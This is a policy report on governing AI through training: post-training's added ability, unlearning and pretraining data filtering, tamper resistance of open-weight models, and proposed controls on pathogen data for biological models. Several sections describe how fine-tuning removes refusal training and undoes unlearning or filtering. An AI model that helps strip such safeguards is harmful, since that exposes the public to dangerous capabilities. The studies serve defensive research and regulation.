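According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates the least it is likely to be capable of, but not the most. This seems about right. Someone who knew GPT-4o's loss in 2024 could have reasonably guessed how well an ordinary chatbot built on the model would perform, but couldn't have learned from the loss that the same quality of pretraining would soon support o3.

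### How reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add ability

Suppose a pretrained model solves a certain kind of mathematics problem once in 50 attempts. After reinforcement learning on thousands of such problems, it may solve half of them on its first try. It has become better at choosing among methods it could already use, and needn't have learned any new mathematical facts. It may also have picked up habits that people rarely write down, such as testing an answer and starting again when the test fails.

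Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge. This could support the idea that pretraining fixes ability, since reinforcement learning would only bring out what is already there. That idea is probably partly true, but it is not much use to a regulator. An ability that works once in 50 attempts has very different consequences from one that works half the time, and pretraining loss doesn't show how far later training can move a model from the first to the second.

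Reinforcement learning also teaches models to use longer inference. A model that writes out its working can break a problem into steps, store intermediate results in the text and return to them. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* compares more training to better intuition and more inference to slow, methodical thought. When OpenAI introduced o1, it published charts of the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition against the compute used for training and for inference. Both charts plot compute on a logarithmic scale, so a straight rising line means that each equal gain in accuracy takes several times as much compute as the one before.

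Longer inference is therefore useful but limited. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of some models that use more compute on each answer. On Epoch AI's index, o3-pro scored only half a point above o3, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3 points above GPT-5.5. The ordinary versions already reason at length, so these differences measure only the effect of adding more inference. Pretraining loss doesn't measure this kind of improvement either because, as OpenAI points out, writing out a chain of reasoning doesn't reduce the loss.

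The ability added by later training has often taken little training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, from August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though it scored 12 points higher on Epoch AI's index. Post-training was then only a small part of OpenAI's training compute, and the company could scale it up faster on a smaller model. Later training took about 9% as many GPU-hours as pretraining for the reasoning version of Olmo 3, but more compute than pretraining for Cursor's Composer 1.5. No leading company has published a comparable breakdown for its 2026 models, so the current share at the frontier could be anywhere in that range.

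Reinforcement learning may not improve all abilities equally. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress. Three showed a jump when reasoning models appeared, and those models then improved two to three times as fast as other models. All three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models and could have missed a change.

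A December 2026 comment on LessWrong, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), observes that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Many people credit the later acceleration to AI agents helping with research, but the commenter suggests that Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. If so, changes in post-training explain the biggest shifts in the pace of both companies' progress before 2026.

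### How fast the compute for a given ability falls

A regulator who watches large training runs also needs to know how long a given ability will keep requiring one. Estimates are rough, and they vary with the scale of the models and what counts as progress.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran the most direct recent experiment. They took a publicly known recipe for building a model and a public training dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newer recipes reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 3.7, and the newer data by a factor of 12. If the two gains multiply, the total is a factor of about 44 over six years, which means the compute needed for the same ability fell by nearly half each year.

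This is probably too low for the leading companies. Patel and Han used only public methods and ran nothing larger than $10^{19}$ FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Some improvements help much more in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design might save only about 10% in a run of $10^{20}$ FLOP but make a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP four times as efficient. No single yearly rate can describe both cases. Patel and Han's experiment also leaves out reinforcement learning, which reduces the compute needed for some abilities by much more.

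Recent Claude models point to a faster decline. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, often much less. The total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models may have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

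xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and scored 147 on Epoch AI's index. All seven Claude models that Epoch AI scored between February and July 2026 got at least 152. Unless every one of them was an exception to McCandlish's statement, Anthropic achieved more with less than a fifth of the compute about a year later. That doesn't make fivefold a reliable yearly rate. xAI may have used its compute inefficiently, and Anthropic can draw on private methods that other developers don't have.

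Total spending on compute may not fall even if individual training runs get smaller. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding $10^{26}$ FLOP, but still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, as 机器之心 reports. Companies need it for experiments and for generating artificial training data. A regulator might therefore find an enormous data centre where no single training run is unusually large.

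### What this means for the claim that training fixes ability

Pretraining matters most for what a model knows and what it can do without writing out its reasoning. Reasoning for longer can't supply an obscure fact that the model never learned, although a model with web access might look it up. According to 机器之心, OpenAI has found that its models can complete more tasks without written reasoning as loss falls. Better pretraining also gives reinforcement learning a stronger model to start from. OpenAI says its models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, which suggests progress in pretraining still mattered after two years in which most of the company's gains came from elsewhere.

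Post-training adds most where success takes many steps and a program can check the result, most clearly in mathematics and programming. Hacking shares both features, so a developer probably can't judge from a model's pretraining loss how dangerous it will be as a hacker. There is less evidence that reinforcement learning helps as much with abilities that are harder to check automatically, such as sound judgement in an unfamiliar situation.

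The claim that training settles much of what a model can do therefore holds up reasonably well if "training" includes post-training, but not if it means pretraining alone. A rule that applied only to pretraining would have treated GPT-4.5 as more advanced than o3, although o3 was more capable. The regulator would also need to keep monitoring after pretraining, which may be harder because most of the work in reinforcement learning is generating attempts, and this could look much like serving customers.

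Open-weight models make the problem worse because someone other than the original developer can do the later training. DeepSeek's results with R1 show that reinforcement learning can raise a model's general score considerably without new pretraining. A test on the day of release measures only what the model can do then, and someone with the weights, a good set of checkable problems and enough chips may be able to make it more capable later.

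## Keeping knowledge out of a model compared with removing it later

Researchers have mostly used knowledge to test whether developers can reliably remove a dangerous ability from a finished model. They remove a subject from a model, or keep it out from the start, and then measure how much further training it takes to teach the model that subject. The more training this takes, the greater the model's tamper resistance. Keeping knowledge out generally works better than removing it, though studies differ widely on how much better. No method yet stops a determined person who has the model's weights and suitable text from teaching it the subject.

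### What refusal training, unlearning and data filtering leave behind

In refusal training, a part of post-training, the developer pairs harmful requests with polite refusals and trains the model on them until refusing becomes the likely response. This changes how the model responds, but the facts it would need to answer remain in its weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

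Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself. In a widely used method called RMU, the developer collects one set of text on the unwanted subject and another of ordinary text. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers that the next layer uses. RMU adjusts the weights so that text on the unwanted subject produces numbers close to a random pattern, while ordinary text produces nearly the same numbers as before. The model then does badly on questions about the subject and fairly normally on everything else.

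Most of the information survives unlearning. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) found that further training restored accuracy to near its original level for RMU and another method. The training text doesn't have to be about the removed subject. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024), 100 training steps (updates of the weights) on general web text were usually enough for a complete recovery. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), cites work concluding that unlearning is not meaningfully more robust than refusal training, because both mainly obscure what the model knows. Developers of new methods often report much better results, but Casper and colleagues know of no method that withstood more than several hundred steps of further training when other researchers tested it.

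In data filtering, the developer chooses a subject before pretraining, uses a program to find and remove text about it from the training data, and trains on the rest. The model can then learn about the subject only from documents the filter missed, passing mentions and neighbouring subjects. However, the developer has to decide early. If the filter is poor, the developer may find out only at the end of a long training run and have to start again.

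### Deep Ignorance

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. By the standard formula for training compute, each took about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, around 1,700 times less than Llama 3.1 405B. The models had the same design and differed in whether their training data included text related to biological threats.

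To find this text, the team had a language model list the characteristic terms in about 24,000 documents on subjects such as virology with possible military uses. A simple program then searched the training data for those terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed immediately. The strict version of the filter discarded the rest and applied the same rule to the data for a shorter final phase of pretraining. In the looser version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final phase and restored the harmless ones, which cut the share removed there from 9.4% to 5%.

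Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used for training. The larger drawback is that filters also remove harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a filter that caught 98% of the documents on its target subject, but only 44% of what it removed was on that subject, and over 8% of the training data was lost.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Models can do well on these questions without knowing much biology, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. In that format, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing.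 Filtering did not noticeably lower their scores on unrelated tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

The team then trained the models further on the original 24,000 documents, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected by the best existing post-training methods. The team mainly compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that also scrambles a model's internal numbers when it processes unwanted text.

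Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models the knowledge they had never learned. Unrelated text can apparently uncover only knowledge that is still in the model.

300 million tokens is a small amount, about 0.06% of each model's earlier training data, and the extra training took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect the training text to be harder to get than the computing power, since WMDP's documents and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. That cost would probably deter an individual more than a government.

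#### When the user supplies the information

Filtered models could still use information they were given. The team prepared 1,000 questions, each easy for a non-expert to answer after reading a particular paper's abstract. When given the abstract, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking made models worse at this, so it complements filtering. But none of the defences held when the team combined further training with supplied text.

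This matters because many models can now search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can give a model the right page could also read it, so the model may add little. That is reasonable for a single fact but less so for a project that draws on hundreds of papers, where much of the work is knowing what to look for and how the findings relate. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and a model that knows a subject might have the same advantage over one that doesn't. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

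### Filtering single tokens

Deleting whole documents is crude because if an article about growing vegetables without soil contains one sentence on food poisoning, the filter must either keep that sentence or delete the whole article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead trained a classifier to label individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their 61-million to 1.8-billion-parameter models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring.

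The researchers tried two versions of token filtering. In one, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model never sees the original. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less damage to the model's ability in biology, a neighbouring subject, than document filtering did.

Rathi and Radford express the effect of a filter as a slowdown:

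$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_0(L)}$$

Here $C$ is the compute used to train the filtered model, $L$ is that model's loss on medical text, and $C_0(L)$ is the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token filtering with placeholders. The token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. The slowdown grew with model size.

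The figure of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model learned in pretraining, not how hard it would be to teach it the subject afterwards. Rathi and Radford tested that separately by training the models further on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. The model with placeholders needed 13 times as many tokens as a model treated with RMU, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many.

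Token filtering also did not make models harder to control, which was a risk because a model with no knowledge of a subject may fail to identify which questions to refuse. After refusal training, the model with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model did not reliably distinguish medical questions from ordinary ones. A developer can therefore combine token filtering with refusal training, at least in models of this size.

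### Training against a subject during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, asked whether a developer could do more than leave a subject out of the training data. They also used medicine, in models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. They ranked web documents by medical content, removed the most medical ones, which held 20% of all tokens, and pretrained the models on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they trained the model for one step to make worse predictions on the most medical of the removed documents.

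In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla L_{\text{kept}}(\theta) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{medical}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\eta$ for the size of an ordinary step, and $\nabla L$ for the direction in which the loss rises fastest. An ordinary step moves against that direction and a suppression step moves along it. The constant $c$ sets the strength of the suppression.

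Glarou and Jaggi then trained each finished model on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, and counted how many tokens of this training each one needed to predict such papers as well as a model pretrained without filtering. The table gives the results in millions of tokens.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
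|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression during pretraining made medical knowledge about 20 times as hard to restore as filtering alone did. It barely affected predictions of ordinary text, but it harmed performance in biology, a neighbouring subject, slightly more than filtering alone. The model's loss on biology questions was 0.59 higher than the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.44 higher for filtering alone.

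Before the further training, the largest model treated with RMU seemed to know even less medicine than the suppressed one. Its loss on medical questions had risen by 4.69, compared with 4.09 for the suppressed model. Yet it caught up after 0.15 million tokens, while the suppressed model needed 2.09 million. Testing what a finished model knows therefore reveals little about how quickly further training can supply the knowledge it lacks.

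The advantage of suppression grew with model size. This is promising, but the last row of the table isn't fully comparable with the others because Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression and heavier token filtering at that size. They also pretrained each model only once. The absolute numbers are tiny too. 0.10 million tokens is about the length of a novel, and 2.09 million is about 0.01% of the tokens the largest model was pretrained on. At the speed Meta reported for Llama, one H100 chip could train a model this small on 2.09 million tokens in about half a minute.

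### Why the studies seem to disagree about filtering

In Deep Ignorance, filtering withstood about 300 million tokens of further training, while in DETER it failed after 0.10 million, about 3,000 times fewer. Most of this gap probably comes from differences in how the studies measured recovery.

O'Brien and colleagues tracked the models' scores on specialised questions over a fixed amount of training, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how much training a model needed to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model. A model can get better at predicting papers by learning their layout, abbreviations and stock phrases, without learning many facts. The comparison also favoured the filtered models, because the unfiltered one had learned its medicine from web pages and got no extra practice on PubMed. Glarou and Jaggi's own results show that models can be equally good at predicting papers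 but differ in how well they answer medical questions. They kept training well past the point where the models had caught up on PubMed text, and the suppressed model was still worse at medical questions than the filtered one.

The subjects differ too. Medicine is very broad, and a model can learn a good deal about it from biology, news and everyday writing. The knowledge that WMDP-Bio tests is narrower and appears in relatively few documents, so a filter can remove a larger share of it.

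The effect of scale is harder to judge. The Deep Ignorance models took nearly 200 times as much compute as DETER's largest. Rathi and Radford found that filtering keeps more knowledge out as models grow. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found that larger filtered models also recovered less knowledge from a fixed half a million tokens of further training, in models of up to 5 billion parameters. But in DETER, the amount of training needed to undo filtering fell slightly with size, from 0.13 to 0.10 million tokens. Larger models contain less of the filtered subject but may also relearn it faster, and it isn't clear which effect is stronger in much bigger models.

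In DETER, Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model they had already filtered, which raised its resistance from 0.10 to 0.15 million tokens. The increase is what unlearning added to filtering, so it doesn't show that unlearning is more durable than filtering. O'Brien and colleagues, and Rathi and Radford, compared filtering with unlearning applied to an *unfiltered* model and found that filtering did better.

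In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the Deep Ignorance models and found that filtering's advantage could disappear or even reverse, depending on how the further training was set up. A model that lacks information will therefore not necessarily be slow to relearn it. Their runs were much shorter than the original ones, and they accept that filtering can still be useful. But the figure of 300 million tokens is best read as a result for one way of retraining the models, not as a guaranteed minimum.

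### What may not carry over

#### Larger models

None of these experiments used a model close to the frontier, and the evidence from a commercial model is less encouraging. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets before pretraining its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut this way. The biology scores of gpt-oss were about what its general ability would predict, so the cut had made no clear difference.

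This is consistent with Deep Ignorance, because halving a dataset is a much weaker step than trying to remove a subject completely. A large model that reads half of the documents on a topic will still come across most of the important facts repeatedly. But the result does show that a developer can truthfully say it filtered its data even when the filtering had little effect. Rathi and Radford also warn that very capable models might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples a filter misses, or work it out from a handful of documents they find through search.

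#### Skills and habits

Filtering works best on facts that appear in a small, recognisable part of the training data. It is much less effective against general tendencies, such as writing abusive text or going along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic content, and these models were not consistently more resistant to further training than unfiltered ones. Their explanation is that a model doesn't need precise knowledge to produce toxic text.

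Hacking is a more important exception. It depends on programming, understanding how systems fail and trying things until one works, and defenders need the same skills. A filter that removed everything that teaches these skills would ruin the model for ordinary software work. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen them without any text about hacking. Roland and colleagues did keep a cybersecurity collection out of their models, but it consisted of research papers, and they measured how well the models predicted such papers, not whether they could break into a computer.

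*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines a separate case, models trained on protein or genome sequences.

#### Beneficial uses

Knowledge that could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous also helps people develop vaccines, so a model that never learned virology is less useful for both purposes. A company that keeps its weights private could offer a filtered model to the public and an unfiltered one to approved laboratories, but it would have to pay for more than one training run.

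To reduce the computing required, Roland and colleagues propose adding a small removable block of parameters to the network for each sensitive subject. When the training program reaches a text on virology, it always adjusts the virology block but adjusts the rest of the network only some of the time, so much of that knowledge ends up in the block. The developer can delete the block before releasing the model, or switch it on for approved users. In an experiment with an 800-million-parameter model and four subjects, one such run worked about as well as five separate filtered runs, and the resulting model resisted further training about as well as the filtered models did.

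Removable blocks also worked better than filtering when some of the data was unlabelled. When the team labelled only half the training text, the filtered models were as good at the withheld subjects as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training. The models with removable blocks were only as good as one that had completed 60%. Nobody labels web-scale data perfectly, so this advantage may matter more in practice than the saving in compute. But Roland and colleagues haven't tested the method at frontier scale or checked whether the separation survives post-training.

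### What a regulator could require

The best-supported requirement is that, before publishing the weights of a highly capable model, a developer train a copy on relevant material, measure what it can then do, and report how much text and compute the training took. DETER's unlearning results show why testing only the released version isn't enough. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company trained copies of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and released the model after concluding that the copies stayed below its own danger threshold. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

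A regulator would have to say what counts as a pass, and researchers have not agreed on this. DETER and Deep Ignorance would give very different impressions of the same filter. *TamperBench* (2026) attempts to set a common standard and applies it to 21 open-weight models. A good test would measure useful answers as well as text prediction, try several ways of training, and let the model look things up, since search can replace much of what a filter removes.

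Governments could also require developers to disclose their filtering in some detail. O'Brien and colleagues found that companies that mentioned filtering for harmful content did not say exactly what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. Requiring developers to keep such records would cost little and would help outsiders tell whether a filter had removed half of the harmful content or nearly all of it.

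Making filtering compulsory is harder to justify in general, but it seems defensible for open-weight models and a short list of subjects such as the enhancement of pathogens. Filtering takes little compute, and the developer cannot dependably remove the knowledge after release. This is also the clearest reason in the evidence for acting before pretraining, because once a regulator sees the finished model, it is too late to filter its data. A law should probably not prescribe a method, though, because suppression during pretraining did best in the largest DETER model, but nobody has yet shown that it works in a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

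Any such list would need firm limits. *Position* (2026) points out that the same filters can be used to suppress information selectively, and that filtering public datasets can affect other models whose developers don't know the data was filtered. A government with the power to keep pathogen research out of models might later use it to keep out political history.

A filtering rule also depends on every developer leaving out the same public text. If one company abroad publishes an equally capable model without filtering, a person who wants the missing knowledge can download that model instead of retraining a filtered one. OpenAI relied on a similar point when it released gpt-oss, noting that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of OpenAI's biology tests.

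## Restricting pathogen data used to train biological models

A developer who filters a language model's training data can't stop anyone else from using the same public text. Governments may have a better chance of controlling the data used to train specialised biological models, because some of the data that could make these models dangerous would come from experiments that nobody has done yet. A state could restrict the results before they become public. This is the clearest case of controlling AI through its training data, although it is still mostly a proposal.

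### What biological models learn from

Biological models learn in much the same way as language models. The Arc Institute, a research non-profit in California, built the DNA model Evo 2 with several partners. DNA has four letters, and during pretraining the model learns to predict the next one in a sequence. The larger version has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters, according to Brixi, Durrant and colleagues in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. Protein models learn from the chains of amino acids that make up proteins, often by filling in hidden amino acids.

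Training on biological sequences teaches a model which sequences are typical of living things. A mutation that makes a sequence look improbable is often harmful to the organism, so the model can roughly predict which mutations are harmful without experimental data. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains that developers usually train the model further on a smaller, labelled dataset to predict a particular property.

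Labels are expensive because someone has to make the variants, test them in a laboratory and record the results. Work on dangerous pathogens also requires secure laboratories and specially trained staff. Web text costs an AI company far less because other people have already written it. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), which summarises a report by the US National Academies, notes that good biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

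Even in those areas, data has cost far more than compute. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. Its training data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that took decades and about $12 billion to build. Three graduate students later took four months to build an open model as accurate as AlphaFold 2's successor, AlphaFold 3.

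Rules aimed at giant clusters miss biological models that take little compute to train, which is why a 2023 US order, since revoked, set a lower compute threshold for models trained on biological sequences. Data seems a better input to control than compute, though Righetti and colleagues are unsure how often data is the bottleneck, and some harmful uses might need very little of it.

### The proposed data levels

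In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) based on what an AI model could learn from it. BDLs are separate from laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Access | Examples of added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open | None required |
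| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants) | Managed | Access logs, download limits, alerts about unusual use |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics move between species, persist or escape detection | Only for people with verified identities | Physical security keys, hidden marks for tracing leaks |
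| BDL-3 | How viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Only for approved uses | Secure research environments, decoy data |
| BDL-4 | What would make potential pandemic viruses worse than their known natural forms | Only after advance screening | Facial recognition, monitoring across institutions |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results could leave. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way through a system called OpenSAFELY. For the most hazardous data, the operators would also stop users from removing the weights of models trained on it, because the weights could retain much of what the models learned from the data.

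Some of the technology isn't ready. Bloomfield and colleagues say that hidden marks are hard to preserve when someone edits a sequence, and that keeping data concealed throughout a research project may be impossible. Existing secure environments also haven't had to support very large training runs.

#### Who would decide

Each developer currently decides what data to leave out of training. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model for studying viruses that was trained on viral data, and judges the risk low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the data infect humans. That judgement may well be right, but the developers didn't need anyone else to approve it.

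Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, security, law and ethics. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The board would review the most worrying experiments itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would bind private companies as well as government-funded laboratories. If Congress did not act, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, could start with rules for its own grantees.

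The deadlines and appeals are a response to problems with access to human genetic data. The NIH committees that control access can take months to answer a request, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary.

The restriction is meant to be narrow. It would cover only newly created data, leave almost all biological data at BDL-0, and lift controls on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. How narrow it would be in practice depends on definitions that don't exist yet. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing research rules for relying on whether a danger is "reasonably anticipated", a test they consider too vague for scientists to apply consistently. Yet their own definitions of the four restricted levels use the same phrase. They expect the board to replace it with lists of virus families, data types and quantities, and writing those lists is probably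 the hardest part of the board's job.

### Whether withholding data weakens a model

#### Evo 2

Brixi and colleagues left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes out of Evo 2's training data. They then confirmed that the model predicted such genomes poorly, and that its scores for mutations in human viruses did not correlate with measured effects. But they also published the weights and the training code, so anyone could try to train the model on the missing genomes.

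Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, further trained the 7-billion-parameter version on 110 genomes of viruses that infect humans and held back another 12 for testing. As a control, they trained another copy on viruses that infect only bacteria.

They measured perplexity, which is $e^{L}$ for a loss of $L$. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. DNA has four letters, so a perplexity of 4 is no better than random guessing. The table gives the median for each group.

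| Version of Evo 2 | The 110 training viruses | The 12 held-back viruses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Trained further on viruses of bacteria | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Trained further on human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |

The original model performed barely better than guessing, so the exclusion had worked. Further training greatly improved performance on genomes included in the new training data but only slightly on the others, where the difference from the control was not statistically significant.

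In a second test, the models had to identify mutations with a property relevant to misuse, in a virus that none of them had been trained on. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the original model did no better than guessing, the retrained one scored 0.59, and a specialised tool scored 0.8. Black and colleagues had to shorten the length of DNA the model processes at once from a million letters to 4,096, which may have lowered its scores.

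*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che et al., 2025) found that how well a model recovers the ability to predict held-back viruses depends on how closely they are related to the viruses used in further training. After 50 steps of training on close relatives, the model predicted a held-back species about as well as harmless DNA. With more distant relatives, 1,000 steps reduced perplexity by about 20% in one case, and 2,000 steps made no significant difference in another. The correlation between its predictions and measured effects of mutations rose from 0.034 to 0.164, which is still weak.

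Righetti and colleagues think the risk of Evo 2 being misused is most likely low even after retraining, since other public models already do better. They are more worried about how little expertise the retraining now takes. One of them, an AI engineer with no background in biology, largely reproduced the result in a weekend with an AI coding assistant.

#### ESM3

Before training the open version of its protein model, ESM3, EvolutionaryScale removed virus-related data, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. Removing this data noticeably lowered the open model's scores on tests involving viruses. The company kept the two larger versions on its own servers.

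Excluding data on hazardous proteins from ESM3's training did not fully remove its ability to produce them. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, report that when testers supplied partial information about known hazardous proteins, ESM3 could reconstruct them in a large fraction of attempts. The direct danger seems limited, because someone who already has part of a known protein could often look up the rest. But the result weakens the case that a model can't produce what it wasn't trained on. ESM3 probably learned enough from the remaining proteins to infer the missing parts.

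#### A controlled study of filtering

Nobody has trained a version of Evo 2 without the exclusion, so the Evo 2 tests cannot measure how much of the lost ability came back. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, an October 2026 study by researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, compares protein models trained with and without such an exclusion.

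The team pretrained models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens from either the full dataset or a filtered version. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8% of entries), while the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11%).

Filtering made the models' predictions about viral proteins worse and left their predictions about other proteins almost unchanged. The loss was greater in larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 when the team removed all viral proteins from the training data. For other proteins, the correlation rose by nearly the same amount with or without filtering.

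The broadest filter removed about 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but raised the 650-million-parameter model's loss on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much. This is encouraging for proponents of narrow restrictions. However, a single virus family accounted for over three quarters of the increase in loss in the largest model, so the averages are a poor guide to the effect on most other families.

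Further training on the removed proteins then undid nearly all of the damage. For the largest model, full recovery took at most $2.4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, or less than $80 of computing. Pretraining that model took about $5.7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP by the standard formula, so recovery took less than half of one percent as much compute. Larger models needed more compute to recover, both in absolute terms and as a share of their pretraining. Filtering might therefore be a real obstacle in much larger models, but the team ran each configuration only once and tested a single design.

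#### What the tests say about the proposal

All the retraining tests used data that anyone could get. The results show that a developer achieves little by leaving data out when other people can put it back. This strengthens the case for controlling the data itself, and the October study reaches that conclusion. The study found that when a filter removed only some virus families, the models mostly got worse at those families and did not make up the loss by learning from the rest.

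Nobody has yet tested the effect of restricting new laboratory measurements, the restriction that Bloomfield and colleagues care about most. Their proposal assumes that such measurements teach a model much more about dangerous properties than sequences alone do. They present this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that several existing models predict how well viruses will thrive from sequences alone. The evidence is also not fully independent of the proposal, because all six researchers behind the first Evo 2 test signed it, and two of them worked on the October study.

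### What governments already do about data

No government appears to have adopted anything like the proposed levels by early December 2026. The closest existing restriction is a US Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025. It limits transactions that would give countries such as China and Russia, or people and companies tied to them, access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. For human genomic data, the threshold is more than 100 people. The rule covers data even if it is anonymised or encrypted.

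The rule shows that a state can define a restricted dataset by its type, its size and who would receive it. But it is meant to protect Americans from foreign governments that might exploit their data. It explicitly excludes pathogen data contained in human genetic datasets and doesn't cover information that is already lawfully public. A list of forbidden recipients would also do little to restrict access to pathogen data, because scientists usually publish it for everyone.

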